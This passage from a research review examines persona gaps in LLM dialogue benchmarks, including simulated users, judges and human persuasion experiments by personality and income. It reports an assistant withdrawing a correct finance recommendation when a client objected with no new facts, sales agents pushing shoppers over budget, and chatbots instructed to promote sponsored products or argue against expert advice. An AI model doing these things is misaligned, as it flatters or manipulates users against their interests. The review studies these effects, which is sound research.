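| Informed, proactive, sceptical | 57.89 | 67.86 | 95.18 |
| Neutral | 55.85 | 63.67 | – |
| Novice, patient, trusting | 51.87 | 52.81 | 94.14 |
| Novice, private, in a hurry, distrustful | 51.24 | 52.29 | 80.51 |
| Novice, private, in a hurry, trusting | 51.03 | 51.66 | 81.13 |

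The seven-point gap between the top and bottom rows is small compared with the persuasion gaps, but it is much better established. Deng and colleagues paired the two users on the same case with the same model, which gave 3,887 pairs. The informed user did better with all 20 models, by an average of 7.08 points (95 per cent interval 6.37 to 7.80). They computed the interval by resampling whole cases, so it allows for clustering.

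Each persona combines several traits, so the main gap doesn't show which trait matters. But some personas differ in only one or two traits. The trusting, patient novice and the trusting, informed user differ only in medical familiarity and willingness to volunteer information, and their task scores are 6.2 points apart. Adding privacy concerns and impatience to the novice lowers the score by only another 0.8 points. Changing initial trust alone changes the score by about 0.2 points.

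Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what users know how to say and choose to say. In one case with Claude Opus 5.5, the informed patient volunteered examination findings, blood results and a scan that the novice never mentioned, and the score was 90 rather than 55. An assistant can make up for some of the missing information by asking questions. MiniMax M3, which had the highest average task score in health, did only about two points worse with the private novice than with the informed user. For GPT-6 Sol, which drew out the fewest facts, the difference was 11.6 points. But drawing out more facts is only loosely related to having a smaller gap, since GPT-5.5 drew out fewer facts than Grok 4.6 and still had the smaller gap.

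The test may understate the effects of trust and privacy, because the simulated users didn't always act out these traits, and a trait that rarely shows in a conversation can't affect it much. The informed, trusting user visibly showed the assigned traits in 81 per cent of the cases where it could, but the distrustful novice did so in only 18 per cent.

In the other domains with task scores, the average gap between the best-served and worst-served users ranged from 1.6 points in mathematics to 9.0 in customer service. Some individual models had wider gaps. GPT-6 Astra completed 95 per cent of customer-service tasks with self-doubting customers but 72 per cent with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues chose this comparison because it had the widest gap in customer service, so the typical gap is smaller.

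### Completing the task and meeting the user's needs

A group can have a high success rate without getting what it asked for. Deng and colleagues scored success and whether users' needs were met separately, counting a need only if the user had expressed it and the assistant had a chance to respond.

In customer service, self-doubting customers had the highest task score, 78.7, but the lowest needs score, 37.1. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their account or order, and it could complete the task without doing so. Customers frustrated by a refusal scored 87.1 on needs. The gap in needs scores was 50 points, compared with nine points for task scores.

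The health table has a milder version of this. Medical familiarity and willingness to volunteer information account for most of the difference in task scores but hardly affect needs scores. The users who are private and in a hurry score about 13 points lower on needs than the patient novice, but they also ask for different things, such as a shorter exchange or an explanation of why a sensitive question matters, so some of that difference may reflect harder requests.

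Of the coding conversations that produced a correct program and were scored for needs, 44 per cent left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. This rate is high partly because 46 of the 100 problems were selected for earlier models having passed the tests while missing a need. The other 54 were selected because correctness had differed between a persona and the neutral user, which probably inflates the persona gap in coding.

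Meeting the user's requests can also make the help worse. In a finance task, GPT-6 Astra recommended a put option (a contract that pays out if a price falls), then withdrew the recommendation when the client objected without offering any new facts. Its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it got full marks for meeting the client's needs. Of the 17 answers to that question that initially matched the expert's preferred answer, 16 were withdrawn after the same kind of challenge.

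The usual success rate for a persuasive system corresponds to the task score, except that the developer chose the task. The charity and bargaining tests have no equivalent of the needs score, so a persuadee who wanted to know where the money goes, and agreed without finding out, still counts as a success.

### Resistant users and quiet shoppers

Two studies from 2025 test systems that do try to influence the user. In *ProactiveEval*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) had 22 models start a conversation and guide a simulated user towards a target. Persuasion was one of six domains. One target was to get an impulse buyer to take up budgeting, which is much closer to the user's own interest than a donation is. They ran each of the 328 scenarios with users of low, medium and high agreeableness, where lower agreeableness meant stronger resistance.

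Results for users with medium and high agreeableness did not differ substantially, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models using extra turns to reach the target eventually. The most resistant users were harder to guide, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, had a clear advantage with them. These models wrote longer messages with more advice and examples tailored to the user.

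GPT-4o played the user and also rated the models' guidance from 1 to 10 on qualities such as tone, personalisation and naturalness. In the persuasion domain, the models' average scores ranged from 6.67 to 9.01. A model can score well for its guidance even if the user then says no, so there could be a small gap in these scores but a large gap in how often users agree.

*Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five sales agents on simulated shoppers built from real Amazon purchase histories and reviews. Shoppers based on people who wrote detailed reviews were "active" talkers, and those based on people who wrote little were "passive". Each shopper also had one of three decision styles: rational, dependent (relying on other people's opinions) or intuitive. The paper's own agent, CSI, keeps a running profile of the shopper to decide whether to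 ask, recommend or persuade. CSI's success rates, meaning the share of shoppers who accepted a recommended item, were as follows.

| Shopper | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Neutral | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Passive | 0.527 | 0.607 |
| Rational | 0.460 | 0.457 |
| Dependent | 0.503 | 0.557 |
| Intuitive | 0.420 | 0.440 |

CSI sold somewhat more to passive and dependent shoppers, but the other agents did not consistently do the same. Across the five agents and two product types, passive shoppers bought more often than active ones in five comparisons and less often in three, with two ties. Dependent shoppers bought from CSI more often than shoppers with other decision styles did, but they bought the least often from another agent, MACRS, in both product types. Rational and intuitive shoppers differed by 0.04 or less in nine of the ten comparisons and by 0.107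 in the other.

Kim and colleagues also measured the share of accepted purchases that went over the shopper's budget, and treated a higher share as better. For CSI it was 85 per cent in clothing. Multiplied by the success rate, that means about 41 per cent of all its simulated clothing shoppers agreed to spend more than they had planned, compared with about 4 per cent for the simplest agent. Intuitive shoppers had a higher over-budget share than rational ones in clothing (91 per cent against 83) and a lower one in electronics (72 per cent against 82). Neither decision style was therefore consistently more exposed on either measure. The large differences were between agents, and they appeared in every group.

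### Which attributes show gaps across studies

Results are most consistent for openness, extraversion and neuroticism. He, Liao and colleagues found that support systems did better with open, extraverted and calm users. Zhang and colleagues found that PPDPP did well with openness and extraversion and badly with neuroticism in both charity and bargaining tasks. This agreement is some evidence of a real pattern, because the tasks differ and one of the studies had far more than eight profiles. But Zhang and colleagues did not specify whether a user was high or low on a trait, so only the first study compared each trait with its opposite.

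That vagueness may explain the conflicting results on agreeableness, which provide little evidence about real agreeable people. In the 300-user test, agreeable users were among the hardest to persuade, which is surprising for a trait that covers kindness and cooperation. In *ProactiveEval*, they were the easiest to guide, as their instructions required.

Gaps between decision styles were among the widest in one study but small or inconsistent in two others. The three studies use different sets of styles, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

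Talkativeness seems to matter when the user holds information that the system needs. It made a clear difference in health consultations but no consistent difference in sales, where a shopper only has to accept an item. If this explanation is right, emotional support should resemble the consultations more than sales, because the supporter has to find out what the problem is. The gap between extraverts and introverts in emotional support is consistent with this.

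None of these newer comparisons groups personas by income. The inconclusive charity test by He, Liao and colleagues is therefore still the only one here that is relevant to whether poorer simulated users respond differently.

The studies that report persuasion success rates by persona also tested old models. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulated users on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Kim and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo, and Yang and colleagues were still using GPT-3.5-turbo in 2026. *ProactiveEval* covers models from around early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Only *PersonaChatBench* covers models from 2026, but its assistants weren't trying to persuade users.

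## Does a gap come from the system, the simulated user or the judge?

In a self-play test, three language models together produce every success rate, so a gap between two persona groups can come from any of them. The system may serve one group worse, for instance by giving introverts advice before finding out what is troubling them. The simulated user may have instructions to resist when playing one group, whatever the system does. Or the judge may score one way of talking lower, so that a quiet "okay, I'll try" counts for less than an enthusiastic yes.

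He, Liao and colleagues attribute their gaps to the system, concluding that existing agents struggle to identify what kind of user they are dealing with and fail to adapt. The gaps alone don't establish this, because a resistant user script or a biased critic could produce the same numbers. But they also ran two systems against the same profiles, with the same models as user and critic. ProCoT succeeded in 16 of its 64 conversations with introverts, and PPDPP in 39 of 64. So a different system could help these introverts, at least by the critic's standard, and some of ProCoT's failures were due to ProCoT itself. (PPDPP was trained with simulated users and a critic, so part of its advantage may come from learning what works on them.) In the charity task, the two systems did about equally well with rejective users. ProCoT persuaded 15 of 40 and PPDPP 14, which is what one would expect if the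 resistance comes from the script.

### Resistance written into the script

In the charity task, 20 of the 40 rejective test users were also instructed to be hard to persuade, and the other 20 to be easy. Success rates by difficulty are unpublished, but PPDPP's 14 successes with rejective users could all have come from the 20 easy ones, while its 33 successes with compassionate users must have included at least 13 of the 20 hard ones. Hard users are equally common in the rejective and compassionate groups, so difficulty alone can't create the attitude gap. It can widen the gap if instructions to be both rejective and hard to persuade make a simulated user refuse every time.

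A language model instructed to play a rejective, hard-to-persuade user follows its instructions by refusing. If a system persuaded every such user, the most likely explanation would be that the user model had stopped playing its role. Part of the attitude gap therefore measures how well the user model follows instructions, and a better planner couldn't legitimately remove that part.

The support personas have a less obvious version of the same problem. He, Liao and colleagues designed them around how clearly users express themselves, whether they need suggestions or reassurance, and how willing they are to accept suggestions, which is evidently what "openness" means. The critic gives full marks when the user has "accepted", so the definition of an open user overlaps with the definition of success.

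The human check of the profiles, which found a fit of 85 to 100 per cent, doesn't help with this. The perfect score for attitude shows only that the users instructed to be rejective reliably were, and a caricature of a rejective person would have passed just as easily.

A persona can also change how a model talks without changing what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested 12 models with personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from a user, and was scored on how often it switched sides. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on how often it switched (0.03, p = 0.67). If simulated donors work the same way, "rejective" affects the outcome because it determines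 the decision, while a trait that only changes the wording may affect the outcome mainly through the critic.

Some evidence points the other way. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) induced traits by altering a model's internal activations instead of its prompt, and compared the effects on ability tests with predictions from human psychology. The effects went in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all 14 matches were for openness and conscientiousness, which matched in seven of eight comparisons each. The three comparisons for other traits went against the predictions. Simulated users in dialogue tests also get their personas from prompts, so the results of Han and colleagues apply more directly to them.

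### Swapping the model behind each role

*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each role matters by changing the model that plays it. It tested four planners, PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP, on all three standard tasks. The last two search ahead through possible conversations. GPT-4.1, LLaMA-70B and Qwen-32B played the system, user and critic in every combination, giving 27 combinations for each planner and task, and 324 runs in all.

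For each run they recorded how often the planner chose each strategy. They then compared runs in pairs with a convergence score. If $P$ and $Q$ are the strategy distributions of two runs and $M$ is their average, the score is

$$C = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)\right],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, $C$ is 1 if both runs use the strategies in the same proportions and 0 if they have no strategy in common. Suppose a planner makes credibility appeals 90 per cent of the time and emotional appeals 10 per cent of the time with one user model, and the reverse with another. The score is then 0.47.

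Changing the user model had the largest effect. Scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in bargaining and between 0.1 and 0.3 in emotional support. On the base-2 scale, this is a bigger shift than the reversal in the example. Changing the system model typically gave scores of 0.5 to 0.7.

The results for the critic are harder to use. Scores ranged from 0.4 in charity persuasion to 0.8 in support, which would mean that the critic mattered more in persuasion. But Huang and colleagues explain the range by arguing that critics agree about donations and disagree about therapeutic progress, which would mean that the critic mattered more in support. Either the figures or the explanation must be wrong. If the figures are right, the critic may matter about as much as the user in the charity task, but the paper gives no separate range for the user in that task.

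This experiment measures strategy choice, not persona gaps. A planner could change its strategies for every persona without changing the gap between them. The experiment also can't separate the user model's effect on testing from its effect on training, because PPDPP and TRIP learn from the simulated user. The results suggest that a planner's behaviour depends heavily on which model it trains and talks with, so a persona gap found with one user model needs checking with another. Huang and colleagues could have done this by comparing success rates by persona across the 27 combinations, but they don't report those rates.

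They also argue that personas in support conversations push simulated help-seekers towards stereotyped replies. This is plausible, but they did not measure stereotyping directly. They infer it because planners' choices of strategy are more skewed with these users.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with different models as the simulated customer. It used the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent has to change orders or handle returns. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the customer model moved the success rate by up to nearly nine percentage points, about as much as the income gap measured for ProCoT.

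### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

Persuasion tests depend on the simulated user being persuaded when a person would be. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged every reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.079 and 0.178.

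GPT-5.5 did best, and GPT-4o-mini, which played the users for He, Liao and colleagues, did worst. None of the models had a persona, so the study doesn't show whether a good description of the poster would have helped.

The models also responded differently from people to some kinds of appeal. Purely emotional replies had persuaded the original poster 42 per cent of the time but persuaded the models only 24 per cent of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. Combinations that included an appeal to credibility worked better on the models than on people. A simulated donor labelled "emotional" could therefore respond too weakly to emotional appeals.

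Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked how people's beliefs changed during a conversation. People talked with GPT-5 about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings the team sorted into patterns, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then went partly back.

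The team then put simulated targets through similar conversations. One persuader was deliberately useless and only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Ordinary language-model targets changed their beliefs more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. One target's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at 3 per cent after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 3 to 92 per cent after repetition. Among six persuaders, the repeating one ranked second with a plain target, first with a target whose prompt described how its beliefs were connected, and last with a target that stored its beliefs in a probability network and updated them by rule.

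Which system looks most persuasive can therefore depend on the simulated user. Moore and colleagues didn't test the repeating persuader on people, but their assumption that people would mostly ignore it seems safe. Their evidence that the network target is more realistic is weaker. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100, and about 64 for the ordinary targets), but when the team compared the targets with what particular people ended up believing, the network and ordinary targets had nearly identical average errors. A language model's ratings of realism are also shaky evidence. In *PatientAct* (2026), a study of simulated therapy clients, GPT-5.4 and human raters ranked the same simulators differently.

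Outside persuasion, studies most consistently find that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 49 per cent of its turns were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 and 29 per cent for people. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

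Better prompts may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their own findings, some features became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7. *AutoSim* (2026) found the same problem in web search, where simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. A classifier could still tell the two apart after every prompt change the team tried.

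Simulated people in distress have similar faults. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclose their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts who reviewed simulated counselling in Japanese said the clients were overly compliant, showed little ambivalence and tended to accept suggestions without qualification. If simulated introverts also open up too readily, the gap between introverts and extraverts could be wider among real people than in the test.

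Personas can also drift during the conversation. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Personas to Talks*, gave models 1,000 personas, had each seek emotional support, and then had a model infer the persona from the dialogue. The inferred personas were more emotional and less extraverted than the originals. Part of this may come from the inference, since anyone discussing a painful problem looks emotional. But the lower extraversion fits the check by He, Liao and colleagues, in which extraversion had the lowest score for fit, 85 per cent. Some of the users they labelled as extraverts may not have been very extraverted once the conversation started.

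### Groups that simulated users match less well

Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether simulated customers match some people worse than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each participant did four τ-bench tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the study can't separate the effects of dialect and race.

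To measure the mismatch, the team sorted tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. With $s_i$ the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ the share of human conversations at that level, the calibration error is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|.$$

| Participants | Success with real users (%) | Calibration error (points) |
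|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Like the absolute gaps between persona groups, this error includes some noise. Even with a perfect match, chance would produce an error of roughly 5 points in the all-ages rows and 8 in the others. The comparison between countries is therefore weak, and the differences in success between them weren't statistically significant. The evidence for a dialect gap in success is stronger, because the gap remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over.

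The simulated customer had no dialect or background, so the test doesn't show whether a model told to write as an AAVE speaker would do better or produce a stereotype. It does show that simulation can hide a gap as well as create one, since real users of the same agent differed by 11 points and a benchmark with only one simulated customer would have missed that.

Simulation can also change who appears to be at fault when a conversation fails. The team read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. They held the agent alone responsible for 49 per cent of the failures in simulation but only 24 per cent of those with real users. Failures with real users more often began with the user, who misread the task or did only part of it. A gap that looks like the system's fault in simulation may therefore have a different cause in real use, though a system that can't cope with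 ordinary misunderstandings is still partly at fault.

### How a reliable critic could still create a gap

Deng, Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence for the critic. They compared its answers with human labels on 50 simulated conversations per task, using the F1 score, which combines how often the critic's answers are right with how many true cases it finds. With ten samples per judgement, the critic scored 93.4 out of 100 in emotional support and 93.7 in bargaining. With one sample, it scored 88.2 and 91.4. They didn't test it on charity persuasion.

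These are good scores, but they are averages over all users. Suppose that 60 per cent of extraverts and 60 per cent of introverts are actually helped. The critic never counts a failure as a success, but it misses 2.5 per cent of the successes with extraverts and 22.5 per cent of those with introverts, who express their relief less openly. The measured success rates are then 58.5 and 46.5 per cent, a gap of 12 points caused entirely by the critic's errors. If the two groups are the same size, the critic's F1 score for detecting success is still 93.3. Nobody has published a critic's accuracy by persona, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

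The labels also came from annotators reading transcripts, who could misjudge a quiet user as the critic might. Users' own reports can differ greatly from an automatic score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, users called the task a success in 71 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those it had passed. When GPT-5.1 was the judge, its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than those from users, but its ratings for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again were much higher.

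Results can also depend on whether the judge plays the user or observes the conversation. When Chen and colleagues asked their eight models to predict the poster's reaction as observers, instead of playing the poster, every model became harder to convince. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a failed argument in 38 per cent of all its judgements as the poster, but in only 9 per cent as an observer. In the charity task, Zhang and colleagues rely on the simulated user to say whether it would donate, while He, Liao and colleagues use an outside critic, so their success rates could differ for that reason alone.

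### Tests that could separate the sources

The simplest test is to change the system while keeping the same simulated users and critic. A system that sends everyone the same neutral messages would be a useful extra baseline. It can't treat users differently, so any gap it shows reflects how receptive the simulated users are to those messages or how the critic scores them. If an adaptive system has a wider gap, the increase comes from what that system does, although floor and ceiling effects can distort the comparison.

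A second experiment would give the system the user's persona at the start. If success with introverts then rises, the earlier failures came at least partly from not recognising them, as He, Liao and colleagues suppose. If success doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may be unable to use the information or the script may not allow any approach to succeed.

To test the critic, researchers could start by having several models, and people who don't know the personas, score existing transcripts, then report how much the scores disagree for each group. They could also rewrite a user's lines to change only the manner, such as from terse to effusive, while keeping the decision the same. Any change in the score would then come from the critic. The user's own report is a better standard, but it has to come from a real person, because a simulated user's report comes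 from the same model and script that may have caused the gap.

Only human data can show whether people of a given kind behave like the simulated characters. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easier and harder tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. To study persona gaps, researchers would also have to measure participants' traits or income and recruit several hundred people in each group to detect a ten-point gap. Some of this data already exists for charity persuasion, because Wang and colleagues recorded how their participants described themselves and how much they gave.

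## Do real people respond to persuasive systems differently by income and personality?

The most detailed evidence on which people give in to persuasion comes from conversations without an AI system. In PersuasionForGood, both sides were crowdworkers, and 546 of the 1,017 persuadees donated while 471 did not. Wang and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on personality, moral values and decision style before the conversation, and asked about income, age and other background afterwards. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to the odds of donating. These are the results for the traits that matter here:

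| Characteristic | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| Care for others (a moral value) | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Rational decision style | 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | below 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | 0.09 | not significant |
| Age | 0.02 | below 0.05 |
| Income | −0.01 | not significant |
| Openness | −0.01 | not significant |
| Intuitive decision style | −0.02 | not significant |
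| Conscientiousness | −0.15 | not significant |
| Extraversion | −0.17 | not significant |

One more point on the agreeableness scale multiplies the odds of donating by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance of donating to 64 per cent. The full list has 37 coefficients, so about two would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Agreeableness and care for others pass a much stricter threshold, but the results for age, benevolence and the rational style are weaker.

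Donors also had higher openness scores than non-donors, but the coefficient for openness is almost zero, probably because open people in this sample tended to have other traits associated with donating.

The income coefficient is close to zero too, but the paper gives neither its standard error nor the unit of income. If one unit is a survey bracket, moving up ten brackets would lower the odds of donating by about a tenth. If it is \$1,000 a year, an extra \$50,000 would lower them by about 40 per cent. Even so, the study was large enough to have a fair chance of finding a large income gap, and it didn't find one. A comparison of the richer and poorer halves of its 1,017 people would detect a nine-point gap in donation rates about 80 per cent of the time. But the average donation was 35 cents, and someone short of money might respond very differently to a request for \$35.

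Wang and colleagues also tested whether some strategies worked better with certain people, using the 252 different persuadees in the labelled conversations. Only one of the 20 combinations of decision style and strategy was significant, which is what chance would produce. In that combination, "foot in the door" was associated with more donations from intuitive people. The results for personality were somewhat stronger, with at least six of 50 combinations significant, such as emotional appeals with extraverts. Even these associations may not be effects of the strategies, because persuaders chose what to say as the conversation went on. For instance, people who have already decided to give are more likely to ask how, and so to receive practical information. The paper reports no test of whether strategies worked differently by income.

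### How the simulated users compare

In the self-play test by Zhang and colleagues, simulated users labelled "agreeable" were among the hardest to persuade, the opposite of the result with real people. The other traits don't match either. PPDPP did well with simulated users labelled open or extraverted and badly with neurotic ones, but none of these three traits clearly predicted donations by real people, and the coefficient for extraversion was negative. Simulation studies agree with each other about these traits, but that may only show that language models play such characters in similar ways.

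The persuaders also differed, so agreeable people may give way to a person but resist a language model. A simpler explanation is that the simulated users, whose descriptions left their level of agreeableness unclear, were poor copies of agreeable people. Either way, a low success rate with "agreeable" simulated users doesn't justify predicting that agreeable people will be hard to persuade.

One gap among simulated users has a parallel among real people. In the charity test by He, Liao and colleagues, the widest gap was between compassionate and rejective simulated users, and real people who cared more about others donated more often.

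Real persuadees also broke promises, which the self-play tests can't capture. Of 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they promised. Agreeable people kept their promises somewhat more often, although the difference wasn't significant. If that difference is real, a success rate based on promises would understate how much more often agreeable people donate.

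### What large experiments with AI persuaders compared

Wang and colleagues had no control group who could donate without first talking to a persuader. Agreeable people may give more whether or not anyone persuades them. To find out who is persuadable, researchers need that comparison to measure how much persuasion increases donations in each group.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI model tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition, on child poverty or facial recognition for example, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

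They adjusted these averages for income and education, which guards against chance differences between the treated and control groups, such as one having more graduates. The adjustment doesn't show whether the conversation moved poorer people more than richer ones, which would require a separate estimate for each income group.

They do break down the results by prior support for the petition. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported it, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. Which group is more persuadable therefore depends on whether the goal is to change people's minds or get them to act. Donating is an action, so by analogy a charity persuasion system might get most of its extra donations from people who already sympathise with the cause.

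AI persuasion also works when the outcome is real money for charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants had a £1 bonus, and the share they donated was 14.7 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1).

The effect was larger in a shopping task. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which one book in five, picked at random, was sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The team recorded participants' age, education and AI use, but compared the results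 across five language models rather than across groups of participants, and left the role of AI literacy to future work.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment on charity, varied the chatbot's personality. It assigned 360 participants to one of eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect donations. Participants who found it trustworthy and competent, or who felt more empathy in the situation, donated more. These were reactions to the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether people with different personalities or incomes respond differently.

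*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset with better economic data, published for other researchers to analyse. It covers 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The records include education, employment, personality, where people placed themselves on a social ladder, and whether they had struggled to pay bills in the past year. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed and said how they would split a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

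These records could show whether people with money trouble report more or less change than others. They can't show how much of that change came from discussing the assigned topic with a model, because everyone did so and there was no control conversation. Dropout is also a concern, because fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, and those who stayed for four weeks may differ from those who left.

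### Personality and opinion change

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested whether extraversion affects how far people are persuaded, using 1,000 participants from the UK. Each participant discussed a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that behaved as an extravert or an introvert and argued for or against. Both versions changed opinions by almost the same amount on average (0.198 and 0.200 points), and the participant's own extraversion made no detectable difference with either. About 500 people talked with each version, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13, so a wide gap between introverts and extraverts in this kind of persuasion is unlikely.

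A second experiment covers all five traits, but in it the AI argues against expert advice. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about a fictional flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

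None of the five traits predicted how much confidence people lost in the experts. Agreeable participants were somewhat less likely to reject the budget, even though they trusted the assistant more. Yazan and colleagues suggest that agreeable people kept the experts' view. If so, agreeable people could be easier to persuade when only one side is speaking, as in the charity task, but harder when the system argues against an authority.

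### Expertise and AI literacy

People who know the subject may be somewhat harder to persuade. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with investment experience to rank three anonymous drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's own. Of those who called themselves beginners or intermediates, 52.0 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 38.6 per cent of the advanced and expert investors.

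Less experienced people moved further towards the AI's ranking than more experienced people did, by an average of 1.40 points compared with 0.96, out of a possible 4. Being less sure might explain why they changed their minds more often, but it would not by itself explain this difference, because random changes would not, on average, bring people closer to an unrelated ranking.

These differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Three others were still significant after correction. The less experienced investors felt more influenced by the AI and gained more confidence in their ranking, while the more experienced ones rated the AI higher on moral trust. Household incomes in the sample ranged widely, but only 14 participants had incomes below \$25,000 and 13 had incomes of \$200,000 or more, too few to compare.

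By contrast, people in the flood-barrier experiment who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to end up rejecting the experts' budget, even though they trusted the assistant's competence less. These self-ratings may partly reflect confidence. The evidence is also weak, because neither this result nor the one for agreeableness remains statistically significant after a standard correction for testing seven characteristics.

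### Tailoring the message to the person

Gaps could also arise because a system uses what it knows about each user. Rahman and colleagues found that matching the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings, but fitting the arguments to the participant's circumstances and values raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Participants felt more influenced by the tailored arguments, though their ratings of the AI's competence, trustworthiness and advice did not detectably differ. The tailored arguments were not reliably more effective on less experienced investors, but the sample of 240 was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

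Yazan and colleagues got the opposite result when the assistant explained its points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. With a neutral tone, this reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Comparisons to a hobby added no information about the flood budget and may have diluted the argument. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study of 77,000 people in which personalization was ineffective.

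For a planner that tries to infer a user's persona, inferring that someone is an introvert may be of little use. It could be much more useful to infer that the person is worried about rent, but none of these experiments tested that separately.

### Why a subgroup difference needs a much larger sample

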